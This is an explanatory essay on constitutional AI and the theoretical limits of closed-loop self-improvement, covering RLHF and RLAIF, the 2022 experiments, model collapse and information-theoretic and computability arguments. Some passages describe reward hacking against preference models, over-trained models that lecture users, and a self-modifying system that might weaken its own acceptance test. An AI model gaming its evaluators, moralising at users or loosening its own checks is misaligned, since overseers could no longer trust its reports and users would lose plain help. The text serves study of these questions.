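# Can constitutional AI improve a model without outside supervision, and what limits apply?

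## How constitutional AI trains a model on its own judgements

Constitutional AI trains a language model by having it criticise, rewrite and rank its own answers according to a short written list of principles (the constitution), then training it on the results. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022), as a way to make a chat assistant harmless without paying people to label harmful answers. The source of the improvement is not obvious. A blog essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023), likened the result to perpetual motion, as if the model wrote an ethics textbook and then learned ethics by reading it. Researchers disagree about whether such training can keep improving a model when nothing outside the model corrects it, and about where any limit lies. Some argue that the loop cannot gain information. Others hold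 that it can draw out what the model already has, up to a ceiling, and still others expect the gains from repeated rounds to compound. Much of the disagreement depends on what the procedure contains and what "better" means.

### Learning from human comparisons

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. Developers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives high probability to each next word in an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue a document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or decline dangerous ones. Developers train it to do so by fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on the behaviour they want.

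By 2022 the usual method for the last part of this was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why developers ask for comparisons: with qualities such as tone or safety, most people find it far easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. A second network, the preference model, then learns to give every answer a number, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher. Only differences between scores mean anything. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

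$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means about 73%. In the final step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers earn high scores.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in situations. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer, so the policy is the model when it produces answers. When the model evaluates answers, it is called the judge. The policy and the judge can be the same network or two separate ones.

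A preference model copies human taste imperfectly, and a policy that trains hard against it will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The standard guard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, one samples an answer from the trained policy, works out how many times more probable that answer is now than it was at the start, takes the logarithm, and averages over many answers. An unchanged policy scores zero. A policy whose typical answer has become twice as probable scores about 0.69. Training then maximises

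$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

where r_PM is the preference model's score and λ sets how much a given drift costs.

How closely this penalty keeps the policy to its starting point depends on λ. In the group's earlier study of human feedback, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set λ to 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to at most about 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The constitutional AI experiments reused all of these settings, so the penalty did little there to keep the policy close to its starting point. The earlier study also found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of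 the divergence for much of training. Bai, Jones and colleagues wondered whether this meant the policy was concentrating on behaviour it already had rather than learning new skills, but they left the question open.

### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The constitutional procedure starts from an assistant trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues made one by applying RLHF to a pre-trained model, using human comparisons of helpfulness. The resulting model follows instructions well, including harmful ones. It can therefore supply harmful answers to work on and criticise them when instructed.

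The next step uses 182,831 prompts that provoke harmful responses. Crowdworkers in earlier projects had written 42,496 of them while trying to bait a model into bad behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. A pre-trained model generated the other 140,335 from a few of the crowdworkers' examples.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the helpful assistant for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add a fixed instruction to the conversation, telling the same assistant to identify specific ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal. It writes that getting into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. The researchers next instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the assistant calls the plan an invasion of privacy, strongly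 advises against it and mentions the legal trouble that could follow.

The researchers then removed everything between the original request and the revised answer, so that the assistant appeared to have given that answer at once. The new pair had the same form as the old one, so they could repeat the cycle, and did so four times per prompt. At each step they drew one principle at random from a list of 16, each consisting of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. The assistant sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers also showed it a few worked examples.

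The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model, rather than the helpful assistant, for one pass on the revisions from all four rounds, about 731,000 in all. To keep the model useful, they mixed in two of the helpful assistant's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests. The newly trained model gives the polite refusal about the wifi straight away, whereas the helpful assistant needed a first answer, a critique and a rewrite to reach it.

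All of this depends on the assistant recognising harm when asked about it, and some models are poor at that. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that the small models Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to find anything harmful during the critique. When that happens, the revision has little to fix.

### AI comparisons, the preference model and reinforcement learning

The second stage is RLHF with a different source of labels, now called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The revision-trained model answers each harmful prompt twice, and the answers differ because sampling involves chance. The paper's wifi example ends before this stage, but it is easy to extend. Suppose answer A declines, explains why, and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password, while answer B declines and then mentions that many people never change the password on their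 router.

The judge receives the conversation, both answers, and one principle from a second list of 16, such as to pick the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." In the basic version, the judge is a pre-trained model, separate from the policy. The researchers read off the probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, rather than having it write a verdict. After scaling, these two numbers, for example 0.8 and 0.2, become the label, which is called "soft" because it keeps the judge's uncertainty.

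One such comparison for each harmful prompt produces 182,831 AI labels about harmlessness. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness and trained a preference model on both sets. For the wifi request, the formula for P(A > B) implies that a preference model that fitted the 0.8 exactly would score answer A about 1.4 points above answer B. In the last step, the revision-trained model answers the same prompts and about 965,000 more model-generated ones. The preference model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If this works, replies like answer A become common and the hint about routers disappears.

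The team also tried a variant in which the judge reasons in writing before it chooses (chain-of-thought). They used the helpful assistant as the judge because it produces better written reasoning than a raw pre-trained model. However, after reasoning its way to an option, the judge assigned that option a probability close to 1, and policies trained on these labels drifted towards extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, which preserved the judge's preference but reduced its confidence.

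During reinforcement learning, only the policy changed, while the principles, the judge's labels and the preference model stayed fixed. The whole procedure ran only once. Bai and colleagues suggested fully automating the cycle by refreshing the preference model with new AI labels as the policy improves, but they did not do it.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether models could judge at all. They had 221 older comparisons between a better and a worse answer, on which models now scored well above 90%, and wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. On the combined 438, written reasoning helped the larger models considerably. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size they used, would match a preference model with several hundred thousand human labels behind it. At 52 billion, then, the AI judge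 was close but not yet level. (Tests of AI judges have moved on a good deal since.)

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" scored the revisions with preference models trained only on human feedback. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. Most of the improvement in harmlessness came from the first revision, and the researchers warned that high scores are less trustworthy. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. For large models, asking directly for a rewrite without a critique made almost no difference to the scores. It therefore seems unlikely that careful reasoning in the critique drives the gain at that scale, and the instruction to rewrite appears to be enough. Adding more principles to the list did not raise harmlessness scores either, though the researchers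 expected it to make the answers more varied.

In the main test, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations and at each turn chose between answers from two models. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots of models, and converted them to Elo scores, the rating system from chess. A lead of 100 Elo points means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The models trained with both constitutional stages scored highest on harmlessness, followed by the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, then the model trained only on revisions, and finally the helpful-only assistant. The constitutional models were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Having the judge write out its reasoning made them slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

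The experiment does not quite show that AI labels are better than human labels, because the human-feedback model was trained under one standard and tested under another. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, such as a flat "I can't answer that", and the model learned to give them. For the new tests, the researchers recruited crowdworkers from a different company and told them to prefer an answer that engages and explains over one that evades, if both are equally harmless. The researchers had also written some of the constitutional principles to discourage preachy or over-reactive answers. Bai and colleagues point out the change of instructions themselves. Some of the constitutional models' lead comes from following the newer instructions more closely, but the published comparison does not show how much.

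The team also measured harmfulness without head-to-head comparisons. They trained a model to predict how harmful a crowdworker would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, then used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 held-out prompts. By this measure, the helpful-only assistant grew more harmful during training, while the human-feedback model and the constitutional models grew less harmful. However, over-trained constitutional models scolded users or added stock reassurance to nearly every sensitive reply, telling people they were valid, valued and cared for.

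Later work has mostly supported the basic result. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that human raters had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback in summarisation and helpful dialogue, and rated the AI-feedback models higher on harmlessness. The same overview cites critics who suspect that many such gains come from using a much stronger model as the judge. If so, those gains are weak evidence that a model can improve itself.

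*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) replicated the procedure on Llama 3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using both the model's own judgements and outside supervision. The model critiqued and revised its own answers, but the comparison labels came from GPT-4o, a far more capable model. The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, and the average score on a benchmark of general conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Problems arose in the critique-and-revision stage. Many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, which a list of principles about harm would not mark as a mistake. The model learned the pattern, and the final version tended to end its answers by repeating the same friendly sign-off.

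### What the authors claimed

The abstract of the 2022 paper describes training a harmless assistant "through self-improvement, without any human labels identifying harmful outputs." This claim covers only labels for harm, and it holds for those, since the AI judge supplied every harmlessness label used in training. The paper also describes the work as moving closer to the possibility of self-supervised alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended without human labels.

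"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" states that its method still relied on human labels for helpfulness. It predicts that these could be eliminated too, but does not show it. Its stated aim is to make human supervision more efficient and better targeted, not to remove it. How much human input the method contains, and whether the constitution counts as part of it, is disputed. The paper also does not claim that the process could continue indefinitely. A single pass that improves the model does not show whether a limit lies just beyond the stopping point or there is no limit at all.

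### Terms for asking about a limit

An external signal is anything that affects training, carries information about the target, and does not come from the model's current state alone. This definition follows *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026), whose examples include proof checkers, software tests, and judges that stay frozen while the policy changes. The second condition excludes random noise, which comes from outside the model but carries no information about which answers are right.

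In a closed loop, the model generates answers, derives every label and score from itself, trains on them, and repeats the process. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) specifies that neither the step that generates data nor the step that trains on it may use any signal about the target beyond the current parameters. Checking answers against known facts or adding new outside data breaks this condition.

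A ceiling is the best result that self-training can reach from a given starting model without an external signal. A stronger starting model may have a higher ceiling. The ceiling may also be far above the model's present behaviour, so self-training can be useful even when a ceiling exists.

Theorists usually state the limit in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose one of two answers is better, with no reason beforehand to favour either. A labeller who always picks the better one supplies one bit per label, one who is right nine times out of ten supplies about 0.53 bits, and one who guesses supplies none, however many labels he gives. A labeller who is always wrong also supplies one bit, since anyone who knows this can reverse his labels. Mutual information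 therefore measures what someone could in principle work out from the labels, and a model may hold plenty of it while giving bad answers. It is written I(X;Z), where X is a target, such as which answers are correct, and Z is the model's parameters.

### Three meanings of improvement

Improving a model can mean making it follow its written principles more closely, give more correct answers, or have better values. A model can easily improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. People can confuse them because a single good example often shows all three. The revised wifi answer, for instance, follows the principle, no longer mentions a fictitious app, and shows more regard for the neighbour.

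The constitutional procedure directly trains a model to adhere to principles. The judge compares answers by a principle, and the policy moves towards the answers that the judge prefers. Another example in the 2022 paper, a request for tips on stealing from a grocery store, shows how little adherence can have to do with an answer's other qualities. In the first revision, the model already advises against theft and suggests food banks. In the third, it adds stronger warnings that theft is illegal and causes harm. The fourth critique, evidently based on a principle about young children, is that the discussion of illegality may be too intense for them, so the model removes it. This improved the answer by that principle but made it slightly worse for an adult who wanted to know where he stood legally.

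Judging whether an answer is correct requires a fact to compare it with. The 16 revision principles in the 2022 paper concern harm, offence and bias, and none covers whether an answer is true. Two of the 16 comparison principles mention honesty in passing. The crowdworkers rated helpfulness and harmlessness, so their ratings provide little evidence about correctness. By contrast, most research on self-training in mathematics and programming is about correctness, because a proof or a program either passes a check or fails it. Applying results from that research to ethics, or the reverse, requires an argument for why they should transfer.

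Improvement in values is the hardest of these to assess, and it is the one constitutional AI was meant to achieve. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, observes that self-improvement seems to work for value learning, although no theory had explained why. Part of the difficulty is measurement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that the designers of a constitution choose principles specific enough to encode some of their own preferences, so close adherence may mean only that the model has adopted those preferences. Crowdworkers' ratings provide a rough outside check, since in the earlier human-feedback study Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on which answer was better only about 63% of the time. Adherence can also rise while values get worse. Bai and colleagues warned that their method also makes it easier to train pernicious systems, since the same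 procedure will train a model to follow vicious principles as readily as kind ones.

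## The view that a closed loop cannot gain information

The most pessimistic answer to whether self-training can keep improving a model comes from information theory. If nothing outside the model enters the loop, a later version cannot hold more information about which answers are right than an earlier one. Similarly, someone who translates a book from a translation can only guess at a sentence the first translator left out. The argument applies whatever "right" means, whether that is following a principle, getting a fact correct or having good values.

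### The inequality for one round of self-training

Li and colleagues describe a round of self-training in two steps. A model with parameters Z_t generates training data D_t, and training on that data produces the next parameters, Z_{t+1}:

$$D_t \sim f_{\text{gen}}(Z_t), \qquad Z_{t+1} = f_{\text{train}}(D_t, R_t)$$

The subscript t counts rounds. The function f_gen covers every step before the parameters change, which in constitutional AI includes sampling answers, criticising and rewriting them, and labelling pairs. R_t is the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. X is again the target.

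X appears in neither formula. It shaped the original parameters, because people who knew things about the world wrote the pre-training text, but it has no further way into the loop. This gives a chain:

$$X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$$

Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Anyone who already has Z_t therefore learns nothing more about X from Z_{t+1}.

To prove the inequality, one counts the information about X in the old and new parameters together, in two different orders:

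$$I(X;Z_t) + I(X;Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t) = I(X;Z_{t+1}) + I(X;Z_t\mid Z_{t+1})$$

The left side starts with the old parameters and adds whatever the new ones contribute, while the right side starts with the new parameters. The vertical bar means "given", so I(X;Z_{t+1}|Z_t) is what the new parameters reveal about X to someone who already has the old ones. In a closed loop this is zero, which leaves

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) = I(X;Z_t) - I(X;Z_t\mid Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

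The subtracted term is the information lost in the round, which is what someone who has only the new parameters could still learn from the old ones. Mutual information is never negative, so the total can only stay the same or fall. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, applied to self-training. It applies to every round, and therefore to any number of rounds.

Random sampling may produce better answers than the model usually gives, but the model can identify them only with information it already has, so randomness does not get around the limit. Li and colleagues describe successful methods as a loop in which the model explores by generating candidates at random and an external signal is used to select among them.

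### A worked case

Take a large set of unrelated yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Suppose a model holds the right view on 80% of them, and that this view sums up everything in its parameters that bears on each question. The uncertainty in a yes/no event of probability p is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Without the model's view, each answer has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing that view reduces the uncertainty to h(0.8), or 0.722 bits, so the view provides about 0.278 bits of information per question.

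The model now retrains on labels from a judge that has no other source of information. The judge copies the model's view but makes a random error 10% of the time. A label can be correct in two ways: the model was right and the judge copied it faithfully, or the model was wrong and the judge's slip happened to fix it. The new accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

and the information falls to 1 − h(0.74), about 0.173 bits. A second round with fresh errors gives an accuracy of 0.692 and about 0.109 bits. After ten rounds the model is right about 53% of the time and holds about 0.003 bits per question, so it is almost guessing.

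Much of this damage is avoidable. If the judge labels each question three times, with independent errors, and the model trains on the majority verdict, accuracy after one round is about 0.783. With more labels, accuracy approaches 0.8 again but never exceeds it, because the majority vote removes only the judge's independent errors, and the model's own mistakes appear in every label. Li and colleagues make the same point more generally, that unbiased noise tends to cancel during training while systematic error accumulates.

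### What an external signal adds

Now let an external signal S influence training. The new parameters depend on both the old parameters and S, so by the same reasoning they can hold no more about X than those two hold together:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information S provides about the target beyond what the model already has. If it is zero, the closed-loop inequality applies again. If it is positive, the model can gain information but will not necessarily do so.

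Suppose a reviewer checks the 80% model's answers, is right 90% of the time, and makes mistakes that are independent of the model's. His verdicts alone carry about 0.531 bits per question. Combining them with the model's views brings the total to about 0.636 bits, so he adds about 0.358 bits. The rest of the information in his verdicts duplicates what the model already had. The model could reach 90% accuracy by adopting his verdicts. A second reviewer who copied the first would add no information.

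A frozen copy of the starting model is a harder case. It counts as an external signal by the definition of Li and colleagues, because it does not change along with the policy. If the policy has slipped from 80% to 74%, a judge that still holds the original views can bring it back. However, the policy and the judge both descend from the same starting parameters, Z_0. Applying the inequality to that common source shows that I(X;Z_t) can never exceed I(X;Z_0) in any round, as long as nothing else enters. A frozen copy can prevent a decline, but it cannot take the model past its starting information. (Li and colleagues put a fixed constitution in the same category as a frozen judge, and whether it supplies anything new is a separate dispute.)

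### Why imitation has no direction

The data processing inequality limits how much a model can hold. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, makes a simpler point: a model that learns to match its own outputs has no reason to change at all. Suppose a model whose answers follow the probability distribution Q trains a successor, R, on samples of those answers. For each sample, the penalty in standard training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the successor gave it. Averaged over many samples, this comes to

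$$\text{average penalty} = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

H(Q) is the uncertainty in the original model's answers, which the successor cannot affect. The second term, the KL divergence of the successor from the original, is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If the original answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time, a successor that does the same has an average penalty of about 0.881 bits. One that answers "yes" 80% of the time has a penalty of about 0.922 bits, even if "yes" is correct.

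Constitutional AI does more than imitate, since it trains on revised answers and then on a judge's preferences. Zenil replies that any objective that moves the successor in a useful direction belongs to the learning system and must be examined as part of the loop. That is fair, but the calculation then rules out only improvement by plain copying. It remains open whether a model's own critiques can supply a useful direction.

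An earlier version of Zenil's paper made much stronger claims. It claimed that collapse becomes inevitable as the share of fresh outside data approaches zero, and that every closed round lowers the model's entropy by some definite amount on average. It also presented a favoured method, which searches over small programs, as a way to escape the data processing inequality. The current version drops all of these claims.

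The claim about fresh data fails because small corrections can add up. If each round mixes a fraction α_t of the true distribution P into the model's distribution, it multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t. With fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the share of outside data approaches zero, yet only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error continues toward zero. With fractions of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the share also approaches zero, but half of the original error never goes away. The remaining error in this model depends on the accumulated correction, which one cannot infer from the share of outside data in late rounds.

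Zenil now gives a narrower result about entropy. Suppose each generation consists only of N random samples from the last one, and diversity is the chance that two random answers differ. Each round removes, on average, a fraction 1/N of the diversity. With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 rounds. Eventually only one answer remains, and if "yes" started at 70%, it has a 70% chance of being that answer. But a model that always gives the same answer has no diversity to lose, and one close to that state loses very little, so no fixed amount of loss per round can apply in every case. Zenil says this result describes pure resampling, not the training of neural networks in general.

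The current paper also includes a small experiment in which a program had to identify the hidden rule generating a sequence of zeros and ones after seeing the first eight digits. There were 48 rules, and each run lasted 14 rounds. In the closed version, the program added its own predictions to its evidence. It predicted later digits with 53.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and found one of the 48 rules. When a verifier revealed one true digit per round at a random position, accuracy rose to 99.0% and the program found 42 rules. When the program could choose the most informative position, it found all 48. In every version, its theories agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so internal agreement could not be used to tell which loops were working.

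As expected, true digits help more than invented ones, but this is not a test of language models. The lack of any warning sign is the more useful result, because a model that checks its revised answers only against its own beliefs could look just as consistent while learning nothing.

Supporters of the information view can also point to the record of self-training. A chess or Go system can generate all its own games, but as Zenil notes, the rules determine who won. A proof checker rejects a bad proof no matter how confident the model is. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the strength of demonstrated improvement tends to follow the reliability of the check, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom. They also report that new systems which critique their own output nearly always tie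 the critique to something external, such as running the code. The papers are a sample, classified by one person and mostly only months old, so the survey shows where researchers have succeeded rather than what is possible. The argument can also become circular, because if "external" is defined broadly enough to include frozen judges, one can usually find an external signal behind a success after the fact. The pattern is better evidence when researchers name the signal beforehand and test what happens when they remove it.

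### What became of model collapse

For a time, the best-known evidence against self-training was model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on the output of their predecessors. In a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite as a central example, rare cases disappeared first and errors compounded in later generations. The result seemed to illustrate the inequality, and some expected the same decline in any model that learns from generated text.

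Later work narrowed the finding considerably. The worst results came from replacing the original data with synthetic data in each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that mixing real data into every round can mitigate the collapse, and Zenil, reviewing this literature, concludes that retaining or accumulating earlier data can prevent the decline seen under replacement. The inequality explains why. If the original data D remain available, the next model depends on D as well as on its predecessor, so it can recover what the predecessor lost. It can also surpass its predecessor if the predecessor had not learned everything in D. It cannot go beyond the information in D and the starting model combined.

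Model collapse is therefore a poor guide to constitutional AI. The 2022 procedure ran once, selected among answers instead of copying them all, and mixed ordinary helpful answers into its revision training. The collapse experiments show how fast a careless loop can lose information, but not that information loss is inevitable in a careful one.

### Can a test recognise every improvement?

A separate argument for a limit comes from the theory of computation. Even if a better version of a model exists, something has to decide whether to accept it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test that always stops can accept every real improvement and reject everything else across all possible programs.

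The proof needs only a very simple idea of quality. Call a program good if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Let the current program p output 0, so that it is not good. Suppose that someone has a perfect test V. One can then write a replacement program q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q, and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so V has accepted a false improvement.
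- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so V has rejected a real improvement.

The test fails either way, so no perfect test exists. Kleene's recursion theorem allows q to refer to itself, because it guarantees that programs can work with their own code. The same proof works for any measure of quality that depends only on a program's behaviour and gives at least two programs different, comparable scores.

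Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a simple accept/reject test, their result is close to Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no program can decide every such question about behaviour. They also show that a search procedure fails in some cases even if it only has to find one real improvement on a list that contains one. A test that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time cannot exist either, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to write a program that the test misjudges, but such a program still exists. A test that consults a person falls outside their theorem, since the person is not a computable procedure in the required sense.

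The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that programs may run for any length of time and that a proposal may depend on the test that will judge it. Limits on computation restore decidability. If each program gets at most T steps to run, and the system considers at most B proposals, each with its own time limit for generation, then a procedure can try them all and find one that scores better within the time limit whenever the list contains one. The self-referential trick fails because q would have to run the entire testing procedure inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores zero.

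Constitutional AI works within similar limits, because a language model does a bounded amount of computation for each word, developers cap the length of answers, and training considers a finite number of them. The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply to constitutional AI as practised. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer outside supervision to a closed loop, since an external test suite is an automatic procedure too and faces the same limit. Moser and colleagues stress that their result rules out a universal guarantee of self-improvement, not self-improvement itself.

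Their other construction is more relevant in practice. It uses ten tasks and a test with a time limit. The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly, so it scores 0 on the test although its true score is 10. The second solves one task quickly, eight slowly and fails the last, so its test score is 1 and its true score is 9. Each later version solves one more task quickly and fails one more. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update passed the test without any deception. Moser and colleagues suggest occasional re-evaluation with a larger time budget, which would expose the loss. Similarly, a constitutional judge that reads one answer at a time misses faults that show only over a long conversation.

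### Learning from limited evidence

An outside check also needs enough evidence for the number of changes it has to judge. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study systems that choose their own modifications using limited data. Each change might look like an improvement on that data and still leave the system with so many possible rules to choose from that fitting the data is no longer good evidence of real improvement.

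Their theorem uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible yes/no pattern. Rules of the form "yes above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no". If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples, there are sets of that many examples that the family could fit whatever their labels were, so a good fit gives no assurance about new cases.

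Wang and colleagues consider the set of all rules that a system could reach by modifying itself. They prove that learning from examples keeps its usual guarantee if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough independent examples from any fixed source, the learner will very probably do nearly as well as the best rule available to it. Because the proof assumes a fixed source, it does not cover a world that changes as the system acts.

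To stay within the limit, they propose accepting a change only if the new rules lie in a family whose size was fixed in advance and the error on separate validation data falls by a set margin beyond what chance could explain. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least a fixed amount, τ. This also limits the number of accepted changes. If a system starts with an error of 30%, the best it could reach is 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, it can accept at most ten.

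Constitutional training easily satisfies the theorem's condition, because it changes a network's parameters without making the network larger. An 8-billion-parameter model that stores each parameter in 16 bits has at most 2 to the power of 128 billion settings, so its VC dimension as a yes/no classifier cannot exceed 128 billion. This bound is finite, but a guarantee based on it could require far more examples than any developer has. The theorem is more informative about systems that rewrite their own code or keep adding components.

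Wang and colleagues assume that labelled validation data exist, which the data processing inequality does not, and ask whether a finite amount is enough to choose well. A closed loop has no such data. Their method also requires the acceptance rule to stay fixed or to change only under equally strict protection, because a system that could edit the rule might have reason to weaken it. An outside signal at the start is therefore not enough if the system can later change how it uses that signal.

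### Better behaviour without more information

The inequality is a theorem, but the step from "the model cannot gain information" to "the model cannot improve" is weak. Li and colleagues grant that a closed loop could in principle preserve all its information, and they attribute actual losses to finite samples, limited capacity and training errors. The inequality doesn't estimate how large these practical losses are. Their prediction that a closed loop leads to collapse comes from these added assumptions.

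A model can also improve while it loses information. Return to the yes/no questions, and suppose again that the model's preferred answer is right on 80% of them. This time, however, the model gives its preferred answer only 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time. Its accuracy is then

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

Suppose the same judge labels each question with the model's preferred answer, with a random error 10% of the time, and the model is then trained to always give the labelled answer. The information per question falls from 0.278 bits to 0.173, the same drop as in the earlier case, but accuracy rises from 56% to 74%. If the judge made no errors, accuracy would reach 80% and the information would not change.

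The two cases have the same information at each stage and differ only in how well the model was using it beforehand. The inequality alone therefore cannot show whether a round of constitutional training will make a model's answers better or worse. It does set a ceiling in this example, since the model cannot get past 80% however much it retrains on its own preferences. How far below such a ceiling real models start is an empirical question.

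### Information that a limited learner can use

Mutual information also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to derive one thing from another. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so in information theory, anyone who has the number already has the factors. Finding them still takes work, and may be impractical for numbers hundreds of digits long. A model that spent a week factoring numbers and then trained on the results could answer new questions correctly without having received any new information from outside.

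The closed-loop inequality is empty when applied to mathematics. Something can carry information about X only if X is uncertain, and whether a given mathematical statement is true could not have been otherwise. Its truth value therefore has zero entropy, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. The inequality is still valid, but this is a serious problem for anyone who uses it to argue that a model cannot teach itself mathematics.

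Zenil, though sceptical of self-improvement, offers a way to describe this. Let M be the unknown, D the available data and B the background knowledge. The accessible information is the most that any procedure can extract about M from D and B within a given computing budget. A larger budget can raise it, but never above I(M;D,B), the total information about M in D and B.

He uses the example of a row of eight boxes, one of which contains a prize. The prize's location takes three bits to specify, and the row contains all three. Someone who has time to open only four boxes has a 50% chance of finding the prize, and otherwise narrows it down to the other four. On average, that person gains two bits. With more time they gain the third, although the boxes haven't changed.

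In a companion to the experiment on hidden rules, Zenil tested how well two methods could predict the next 64 digits of a sequence from the first 16. A small neural network trained on only those 16 digits predicted 54.4% correctly. A search through possible generating rules, which averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted the 16 digits, reached 74.8%, and its predictions improved without new evidence as a larger budget let it consider longer rules. However, the catalogue it searched contained every hidden rule, an advantage nobody can give a model working on an open problem.

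Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a related result for classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. As the inequality suggests, processing the data first does not help an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities, but it can help one that must learn from a finite sample. They study a classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points in a space of many dimensions. It estimates the centre of each cloud from examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. In their balanced setting, projecting the data into fewer dimensions while preserving the distance between the true centres always lowers the approximate error.

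When the centres are four standard deviations apart in 1,000 dimensions and the classifier has ten examples of each category, Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives an error of about 30%. Projecting the data to 100 dimensions lowers the error to about 10%, compared with 2.3% for the ideal classifier. The projection removes variation that made the centres hard to estimate, without adding information to any data point. Turgeman and Tirer also mention earlier work, including a 2020 study by Xu and colleagues, on variants of mutual information that account for transformations of the data.

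Defenders of the information view can reasonably reply that choosing the right projection itself takes information, because it depends on where the two clouds lie. Turgeman and Tirer show how to learn the projection from additional unlabelled data, but those data are a further source of information. A language model may have absorbed similar structure in pre-training, but self-training would then use that information rather than add to it. Zenil's accessible information has an upper limit for the same reason. Computation can uncover what the evidence implies, but not facts that the evidence leaves open, such as whether a particular bridge reopened last week.

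A model also has to recognise which of its new conclusions are right. If it can do reliable arithmetic, it can easily check a factoring answer itself, for example by multiplying 89 by 97 to see whether the result is 8,633, and then train on the answers that pass. Ethical questions seldom have such a check, so extra computation might only give the model more elaborate arguments for its existing mistakes.

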